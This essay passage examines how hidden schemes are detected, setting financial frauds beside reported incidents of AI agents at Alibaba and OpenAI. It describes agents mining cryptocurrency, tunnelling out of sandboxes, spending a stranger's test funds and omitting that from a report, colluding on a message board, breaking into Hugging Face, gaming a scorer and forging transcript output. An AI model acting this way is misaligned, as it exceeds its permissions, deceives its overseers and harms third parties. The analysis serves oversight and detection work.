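The lies only partly explain what happened at Credit Suisse. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted more than 80 interviews. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) quotes its finding that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". At least half a dozen units were responsible for watching for such risks. The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* says that Archegos repeatedly broke the bank's exposure limits and that staff didn't deal with it. Between 11 and 19 March, days before the collapse, the bank agreed to return $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos. BNN Bloomberg quotes the report as concluding that the staff had all the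 information they needed to see how large and urgent the risks were. Senior managers did not know of the exposure until the fund collapsed. The report found no crime at the bank.

The SEC says the fraud began by September 2020, so it lasted at least six months before the banks understood their position. Attribution was then immediate because every bank knew who its client was, but punishment took years. A jury convicted Hwang and Halligan in July 2024, and a judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison that November and Halligan to eight years in January 2025. The court also ordered Hwang to pay more than $9 billion in restitution, according to Legal Newsline. In January 2026, Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction* reported that he was free on bail while he appealed.

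Becker and Tomita pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. The judge spared Becker prison in September 2025, saying his testimony had been crucial to the conviction. Neither had an obvious reason to speak up earlier, because both had chosen to defer a large part of their pay, and its eventual value depended on how well Archegos did.

### Salaries in stolen names

Unlike Archegos's banks, which knew who their client was, the companies that hired North Korean developers did not know who was working for them. North Korea uses such workers to earn money despite international sanctions, and Fortune (2025) puts the proceeds from US and European companies at up to $600 million a year.

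The best-documented scheme operated through Christina Chapman's home in Arizona. North Korean developers applied for remote jobs under stolen American identities. The companies that hired them sent laptops to Chapman, who kept them at her house so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Their pay went through her accounts, and she took a share. *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (Schneier, 2025) cites court documents that date this "laptop farm" from October 2020 to October 2023.

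The scheme used 68 stolen identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that the workers got jobs at 309 US businesses and two international ones. Chapman hosted more than 90 laptops and shipped another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The employers included a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. Workers also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, but WYSU (2025) reports that those attempts failed.

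The work brought in $17.1 million, or about $475,000 a month and $55,000 per company, according to Gerut (2025). The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* describes the jobs as six-figure roles. If so, many of the jobs must have lasted only a few months, or some of the companies paid very little.

Hiring someone remotely produces many records. American employers usually check a new employee's identity, withhold tax and report wages to the tax authorities. The last column of this table is an inference about what someone could have seen by comparing records across companies, which no single employer could do.

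| Record | Who would hold it | What it would show by itself | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Each employer | A real American's details | The same person working for several companies |
| Laptop delivery | Employer and courier | A computer going to a US address | Dozens of companies' computers going to one house |
| Login records | Each employer | A connection from the United States | Many employees sharing one connection |
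| Payroll and tax | Employer and tax authorities | Wages in an American's name | Income that the named person never received |
| Pay deposits | Chapman's bank | Money coming in to a customer | Many people's wages reaching one customer |
| Parcels sent abroad | Shipping company | A package to China | Company laptops leaving the country |

The 68 identities were used at 309 companies, an average of more than four companies each. A shared list of new employees might have revealed the repeated names, but companies don't normally show each other their payrolls. Courier firms and banks were better placed to notice, since one of them could have handled many of the deliveries or payments, but it would have needed a reason to look. Only the 68 Americans could have recognised the fraud from a single record, and they would first have had to learn that someone was earning wages in their names.

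In 2023, about three years after the scheme began, investigators raided Chapman's house and found 90 laptops, arranged so that she could tell which device was meant for which worker. She had attached notes giving the company and the stolen identity for each one. For the laptops still in the house, investigators could now make the comparison that no employer could have made.

Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. She has said she helped the North Koreans unwittingly, which is hard to reconcile with the notes. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

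The salaries were paid out monthly over three years, and most of the money was gone before anyone tried to stop it. The judge ordered her to forfeit $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans, under 2% of what the workers earned, and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help. Together, the two sums were less than 3% of the workers' earnings. After the Binance theft, US authorities reached about 19% of the stolen money because companies had frozen coins within days.

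Chapman's case was one of the largest of its kind that the Justice Department had charged, but her workers together earned an average of only $5.7 million a year. That is about 1% of the $600 million that North Korea may be earning annually from remote workers. The $600 million is an upper estimate and could be much too high, but even if the true total were a tenth of that, her workers would account for less than a tenth of it.

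### The people in between

A nominee holds property or an account in their own name on another's behalf. Chapman did this with the workers' pay, and her house served as their apparent location. The banks did something similar for Archegos, although they owned the shares outright and held them to protect themselves. Nominees make official records misleading without anyone altering or deleting them. A payroll entry can show the correct amount, date and bank account but name the wrong person.

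Nominees can also be cheap. Chapman's fees came to about 1% of the workers' earnings, or roughly $59,000 a year. She took on most of the risk, because she was in Arizona and American police could not reach the people she worked for.

According to a statement on the case quoted by WYSU, even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". Officials have an interest in saying this because it discourages other helpers, but the way the scheme worked supports the claim. Somebody had to receive the laptops at an American address, and even the devices sent abroad went through Chapman first. An AI could do the programming itself, without overseas developers, but it would still need a name, a delivery address and a bank account. It might get these from human allies, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

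Helpers can become witnesses, and a witness can explain what a bank record leaves out. Becker could tell a jury that the 35% figure was false and who had taught him to use it. But in both cases the helpers admitted what they had done only after the scheme had failed. Until then, they were making money from it. Early warning is more likely to come from people who see part of the scheme and gain nothing from it, such as the bank employee who asked about GSX. Tomita had a ready answer for him or her, and the warning went no further. (Whether an AI could avoid the problem by working through an owner who does nothing illegal is a separate question.)

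### How long hidden money usually stays hidden

The Archegos and Chapman cases are famous for their size, so they may not be typical. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes evidence on more ordinary cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025.

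The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, while 13% lasted more than three years and 5% more than five. The median was eight months for ordinary employees and 23 months for owners and executives, who are presumably better able to override checks and deflect questions. Chapman's fraud lasted three years, which is long but not extraordinary. The Archegos fraud was shorter than the median, and it involved so much borrowed money that a few days of falling prices ended it.

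Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, far more than internal audit, which came next with 15%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. This partly supports the argument from counterparties, because the people around a fraud are the most likely to expose it. It also suggests that records on their own expose far fewer frauds. Most of the fraudsters had also tampered with the evidence. Only 11% made no attempt at concealment, and 39% created false paper documents.

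Frauds detected through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those that organisations learned about from the police. Some of that gap may be due to the type of fraud rather than how it was detected, since monitoring is best at catching simple, repetitive thefts.

In the ACFE's data, frauds with more participants didn't come out sooner, although more people could have talked. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more, but the median loss rose from $55,000 with one to $324,000 with three or more. Each extra accomplice is another possible witness, but is also one fewer colleague who might have reported the fraud, and can help get round checks that require two people. An AI with several human helpers might benefit in the same way.

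These figures cover only detected frauds, so they probably understate the lag. Organisations referred only 54% of the ACFE's cases to law enforcement, and they gave fear of bad publicity as one reason for not referring the others.

The figures may also overstate the chances of catching an AI. According to the ACFE, 84% of the fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. An AI has no private life that could make colleagues suspicious. If it works through people, they may show such signs, and their co-workers, customers and suppliers could still report them. Far fewer people could send a tip if it earned money through software alone.

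## AI agents that took computing power and funds: ROME and the test-network wallet

Two AI agents have taken resources through software alone, so no colleague or customer could have reported them. ROME, a model in training at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. A model in training at OpenAI used someone else's account to pay a fee in a test currency with no value. Neither did much known harm. Investigators could tell that an AI was responsible only because the developers had kept records of what their models did.

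### The firewall alert at Alibaba

ROME is an open-source model that writes software and does other multi-step tasks. Its developers' technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident. They were training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and it saves a step-by-step record of each attempt because training uses those records.

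Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The engineers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. This was reasonable, since criminals often break into servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the traffic would have looked much the same. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had issued the commands that caused the traffic. These commands were neither in the task instructions nor needed to complete the tasks.

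ROME had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. Firewalls mainly block connections that start outside the network, so a reverse tunnel gets past them by starting the connection from a machine inside. A machine outside can then send commands back through the tunnel.

The firewall alerts revealed a problem but not who was responsible. The team identified ROME from the training records, where nobody had noticed the mining until the alerts prompted a check. The team's account gives no dates, so readers cannot tell how long the mining went undetected. It also omits the address that would have received the mined currency, which outsiders could have used to look for payments on a public ledger.

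### Was ROME seeking resources?

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented the incident as an escape, under the heading "AI wants to break free". The developers more cautiously described the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That phrase could mean that ROME sought money and computing power because they are useful for many goals, or that training produced the behaviour without any such aim.

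The choice of activity favours the first explanation. Mining turns processor time into money, and nobody had prompted ROME to do it. A tunnel to an outside machine would also help a system act without supervision.

On the other hand, reinforcement learning leads a model to try many actions, including useless ones. ROME's training data included terminal sessions from developer forums on subjects such as system administration, where tunnels are routine. Each task also ran in its own sandbox, so it is hard to see how currency mined during one task could have helped with the next. The developers don't report that ROME spent any of the currency or planned to.

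The published account does not include ROME's written reasoning just before it started mining, or figures showing whether the behaviour became more common as training went on. Either might help to settle whether the mining was a by-product of training. Without them, it is safer to assume that it was. ROME still took computing power that its owners had assigned to something else.

After an alert, a model that was mining to get money would have reason to find out which traffic sets off the firewall's alarm and to mine more slowly, but a model that was mining by accident would not. ROME's developers responded to the mining by building training tasks with similar opportunities for unsafe behavior, along with examples of an agent completing the tasks safely.

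### A fee paid from a stranger's account

OpenAI reported the other case on its alignment research blog. On 26 June 2026, an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a training task that involved a cryptocurrency trading prototype. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the model had to replace placeholder addresses with working smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The contracts were to go on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Putting a contract there costs a fee in Sepolia's own currency, which has no market value. OpenAI had not given the model any funds or permission to spend from an account it found for itself.

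Developers normally get test currency free from websites called faucets. The model failed to get any this way, so it wrote a script to try well-known recovery phrases. (Programmers publish some recovery phrases, also called seed phrases, for testing.) The script checked 362 addresses and found one with enough currency to pay the fee.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's next question: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model answered that funds under a published phrase were "effectively abandoned" and that the currency was worthless, then spent them. CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds* adds that the model's first attempts to submit the transaction failed, and that it then found other network providers that would accept it.

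In its final report to OpenAI, the model wrote that it had deployed the contracts. According to CoinGape, it also mentioned that a trading button in the app was still locked, but left out the account it had used and the fee it had paid from that account.

Press accounts disagree about whether the agent concealed what it had done. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* states that it did. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model had already justified the spending to itself and saw no need to explain. The quoted reasoning shows that the model doubted whether the spending was right, which OpenAI would obviously have wanted to know, but not that it decided to keep quiet. OpenAI itself concluded that a model can "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's ...".

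OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. A month earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published its findings on a much larger July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель OpenAI взломала чужой криптокошелёк ради оплаты комиссии в Ethereum* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it found the wallet case by extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to records of earlier activity. The report appeared on 16 October, three weeks after the discovery.

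### The transcript as a trail

The payment had been on Sepolia's public ledger for all of those 91 days. The entry showed an address paying to deploy a contract, with a valid signature, but not that the signer was an AI or had no right to the account. The recovery phrase was public, so anyone could have signed. Addresses are usually linked to names through exchanges that know their customers, but that was no help here because people have little reason to move worthless coins through an exchange. Whoever set up the account had lost nothing of value and was unlikely to complain.

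The model's transcript revealed what it had done. A transcript is the developer's record of a run, and it contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued, the results and the final report. The commands and results are harder for a model to falsify because the software around it records them automatically. The model writes the reasoning and the final report itself, and can leave things out of both.

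The final report in the wallet case did not mention the payment. The commands showed what the model had done, and its reasoning showed that it had recognised an ethical question and how it had answered it. An AI trying to stay hidden might write nothing revealing in its reasoning. Its developer would then have to recognise the misconduct from the commands, which could be much harder. A script that searches 362 addresses for money is conspicuous once someone looks, but a model could hide a few lines like that in a long program.

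Transcripts are strong evidence for attribution, where public ledgers are weakest. They show which model acted, on which task and under what instructions, even months later if the developer keeps them. But only the developer can read them. The owner of the Sepolia account could not have asked to see the transcript without knowing that OpenAI was involved, and had no way to know that. The public knows about both incidents because the developers chose to disclose them, and a company could choose to withhold an embarrassing transcript.

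A developer also has to look for the evidence. OpenAI had it from the first day but found it only when it widened its search. It has since added safeguards against live internet access in such cases, and its monitoring now covers all traffic and is meant to alert security staff if a model gets online. If that works, the delay in detecting a similar case could fall from months to minutes. The monitoring would not help with a copy of a model running on somebody else's servers, because the original developer would have no transcript.

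### Agents with their own wallets

Neither ROME nor the OpenAI model is known to have kept any money. Researchers have considered what would happen if an agent kept money in a wallet that only it controlled.

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that such access would create new kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. By autonomy they mean that harmful activity would be hard to stop, because public blockchains are designed to work without a bank and nobody can normally reverse a transaction. Anonymity means that investigators might be unable to connect an address to a particular AI, or even to tell that an AI was using it. A misaligned AI that raised money by routine trading could look like any other trader.

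A smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically once a condition is met, so a seller doesn't have to trust the buyer or know who they are. The agent could use such contracts to hire criminals or to buy from honest suppliers who didn't know their customer was an AI.

The paper illustrates all three with an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings by any method. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Victims may be unable to find out who is behind it, and the contract can keep taking their money after the agent is shut down.

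The agent would still depend on other parties, though on fewer of them than an agent with a bank account.

| What the agent needs | With a bank account | With its own wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere to hold money | A bank, which checks identity and can freeze the account | Nobody |
| A way to pay | A bank, which can block some payments and reverse others | A blockchain, where no single party can normally do either |
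| Money with a stable value | A bank | A stablecoin issuer, which can freeze its coins |
| Ordinary money in exchange for cryptocurrency | Not needed | An exchange, which often checks identity |
| Computing power | A cloud company | A cloud company or other hardware owner that accepts cryptocurrency |
| A model to run on | An AI company, or the agent's own copy | The same |

Stablecoin issuers may be the most useful of the remaining parties. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a multi-university research group, finds that the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins. A handful of companies issue most of these, including Tether and Circle, which froze part of the Binance money. An agent could avoid the risk of a freeze by holding bitcoin, but it would then be exposed to large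 price swings. Marino and Juels are less hopeful about freezing, because stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them.

An exchange can ask for identity documents, but the agent needs an exchange only if it wants to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. It may never have to do that if its suppliers take cryptocurrency. It could also look for an exchange with lax checks, as human criminals do.

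Computing power is harder to do without. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technology for an agent that covers its own running costs already exists, but that in practice the agent would depend on companies willing to accept cryptocurrency for computing power and access to a model. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent could rent processors through decentralised markets, where many separate owners offer hardware. Any of these suppliers could switch off its own machines, but it would have no reason to unless it realised that something was wrong with a customer who paid on time.

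### Could such an agent be unstoppable?

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its sandbox and copy itself. Their review cites experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. Copying themselves to outside servers was harder. In tests by Black and colleagues, models managed many of the separate steps, such as starting up rented servers, but could not complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

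The review also cites evidence that the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, so these results may soon be out of date. Still, they show that asking customers who they are can stop an agent that has most of the necessary technical skills, a protection that suppliers give up if they accept anonymous payment.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes a design for an agent with its own identity on a blockchain and describes how humans could lose control of it in stages. A person who funds the agent can stop paying, but this no longer works once the agent earns money and controls its own spending. If secure hardware or a group of computers holds the agent's key, the operator cannot withhold that either. The agent would still depend on the blockchain, but few people would shut down a blockchain to stop one agent. The paper therefore recommends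 that developers build in a way to pause such agents by vote before letting them earn money and reproduce.

Other proposals include spending limits, human approval for unusual payments, and automatic suspension when an agent's spending suddenly changes. These could work for agents whose developers install them, but an agent that secretly set up a wallet would not have them. For such agents, Marino and Juels propose research into detecting the patterns that AI agents leave in blockchain transactions, which no one currently has the job of looking for.

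Ari Juels co-wrote both the 2025 paper and the review, so their agreement is not independent support. The 2025 paper acknowledges several objections: public ledgers can expose their users, Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, and some of the supposedly new harms may be familiar crimes carried out by an AI.

Some AI agents with wallets have already lost money through mistakes or attacks. In a revised version of their paper, Marino and Juels describe one agent, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had given it a malicious command.

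A separate study from the same initiative surveyed more than 1,900 projects, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. Most of the platforms that advertised AI agents showed no clear evidence that the agents were trading on their own, although the platforms' tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion. If a ledger doesn't show whether a human or an AI made a trade, it can't be used to detect an AI posing as a human trader or a business passing off human trading as the work of an AI.

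## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. By then, agents had been misusing one of OpenAI's own servers for at least two months, and OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times without foreseeing what the trouble would lead to. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

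### Notes on a package server

The agents ran in sandboxes but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal server running Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Many sandboxes shared one server and one login, so an agent could see what others had left there.

OpenAI traces the misuse to tasks that agents could not do. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent was missing a file, so it wrote a note there asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report goes back further, to a file that agents wrote on 20 April, 82 days before the intrusion.

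By 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. That same day, other agents found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed online, and used them to create a repository and a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's platform. This activity left traces on the platform more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

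### The signals and how people read them

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | An alert about a scan of the internal network | As part of a hacking test | Let the test continue |
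| 4–5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A server failure and a second alert | As a break-in to one server | Rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several odd events that fitted together | As an intrusion | Locked the attacker out |
| 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An alert about unusual access requests | As agents misbehaving inside OpenAI | Stopped the tests and investigated |

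Around 26 May, a team saw agents writing to one another and getting online, the two things that mattered most in July. OpenAI's report doesn't say what the team made of this or whether it told anyone. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating.

The 27 June alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

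OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A likely one is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so a scan looks like normal work unless someone checks the target. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, and on 29 June they began running their own programs on it. Responders found this only after the server broke down.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigating the failure the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route that the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The repair was quick and fairly thorough, but it did not address the agents' behaviour. The cyber evaluations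 resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and that day they set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

Cleaning a server could not undo what a model had already learned. Most of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the start of its training to 11 June, when the first message board was in use. He took his dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the model probed the systems around it more and more as training went on. It was rewarded for some of this probing.

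The three signals came from a team's observation, a network monitor and a broken server, but they were less independent than their different sources suggest. The agents had a legitimate reason to be on OpenAI's systems, and from June the hacking test offered an innocent explanation for much of what they did. The same explanation might have seemed to fit further alerts of the same kind. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to get online. The agent then found another way out, but OpenAI reports no alert to its staff.

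OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now writing rules on what staff must escalate and who can stop a run. All of this history comes from OpenAI, and the outside researchers who later investigated the intrusion agreed not to examine how the company had handled it.

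### Hugging Face notices a stranger

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data, and it worked. By the afternoon agents were running commands on those servers. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. During that time they copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

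Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to pick out security signals worth a person's attention. Several events together revealed the intrusion, though no single one did. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July. The last action it recorded came a little under two and a half days after the first leak of data, early on Saturday. Human intruders have often gone unnoticed for months. The company evidently thought it could have been faster, because it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

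Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly by ordinary standards, but only after most of it had happened. A large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, had already stopped simultaneously around 01:30 on 12 July, and activity never recovered. The outside investigators think an external process ended their runs.

From the start, Hugging Face said that its attacker was an AI system. It had recorded more than 17,000 events across many short-lived sandboxes, in a pattern like that of the software security researchers use to run agents. Most of the agents ran on a model that its developer had never released, but Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was involved. It supposed that someone had either got round a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still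 described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to analyse its logs. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

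On 28 July Hugging Face published a much fuller reconstruction, which Willison (2026) describes as extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a passage from its account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It rebuilt them from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox.

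### Matching two sets of records

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the announcement. As a customer, OpenAI wanted to know whether the attacker had reached any of its data.

Two days later, just after noon UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual access requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders connected these to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these credentials to interfere with the tool. Earlier agents had also left keys and code on the server that could have warned OpenAI's staff. Agents from a different internal model had already used them that day to regain administrator access.

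OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating the separate activity that had set off this alert. On 20 July its investigators went through files from an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had found the account's login details in a public archive and had been storing files in the account since 9 July. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

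| Evidence | What Hugging Face had | What OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Two that it had already replaced | The same two, in files the agents had stored |
| Outside storage account | Its name, from the investigation | Its name and the files in it |
| Artifactory server | Its network name | The server and its contents |
| The attacker's actions | Logs of what happened on its systems | Transcripts of what the agents did and wrote |
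| The attacker's identity | An unknown AI system | Its own models, but no known victim |

The shared password alone might have been a coincidence, since the credentials were public, but the storage account and the server name made that very unlikely. Either company might eventually have made the connection alone. Hugging Face had the name of a server that belonged to OpenAI, though it is unclear whether it had recognised it, and OpenAI had transcripts that described the attack. Comparing their evidence took them a day. Archegos's banks also each held only part of the evidence, but they could ask only Archegos about the rest.

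OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

### What the agents were after

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. They could not query the internal model. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that they noted any important removals. They also admit that, when they made judgement calls in the drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

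OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but here it ran with reduced safeguards.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

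Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, but much of the agents' work over the next four days went into trying to fool one.

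Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differ somewhat. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes them as looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier transcripts, so most showed both. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators did not check its results closely. But they had the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer motive mostly from the intruder's actions.

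Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were seeking money or lasting power. They gathered credentials, servers and administrator rights because these might help them score higher on a test. This case fits the idea of convergent instrumental goals better than the mining at Alibaba does, because here the agents wrote down their reasons for seeking access.

In the ACFE's fraud cases, schemes most often came to light through tips. The intrusion had 700 participants, but when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Many agents had written that the attack was out of bounds, and one refused to take part for that reason, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the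 main attack joined in. A clear reporting channel might have produced a tip or two, but without one, hundreds of participants were no more likely to expose the scheme than a few would have been.

### Falsified commands

The agents also found ways to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another, or show output that the command never produced. Wijk and colleagues found clear examples of this in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in some kind of tampering.

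Every forgery the investigators found was a small, obvious test, such as a marker word in place of the real output. They looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but point out that good ones would be hard to find. The transcript recorded the steps agents took to set up a forgery, so a careful reader could see where the transcript stopped being reliable. Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators saw no case in which this worked on the real transcript.

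All this was aimed mainly at the imaginary scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check blocked their next step. They showed little interest in deceiving people. The clearest cases affected Hugging Face, where agents labelled malicious changes as things like routine diagnostics, which staff might have overlooked. OpenAI's review also found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

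OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained falsified output. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate record, but neither report explains this, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing theirs. Whether the record is separate matters because forged output can mislead a monitor that reads it, even if the forgery was meant for someone else.

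The investigators searched for attempts by the agents to disguise their written reasoning and found none. One agent thought its reasoning might not be logged at all. So the reasoning described the cheating openly, often in the same passage as the plan to hide it from the scorer. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often people would catch an AI that was more careful about what it wrote.

### Reading what survived

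OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from the part of the server that held the main message board, including about 1.2 million messages or fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find out which agent had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action in a transcript and six more to a likely agent, but could not place the last one. The record has gaps because agents' sandboxes sometimes reset and lost recent activity. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

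The agents themselves had trouble with attribution. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were.

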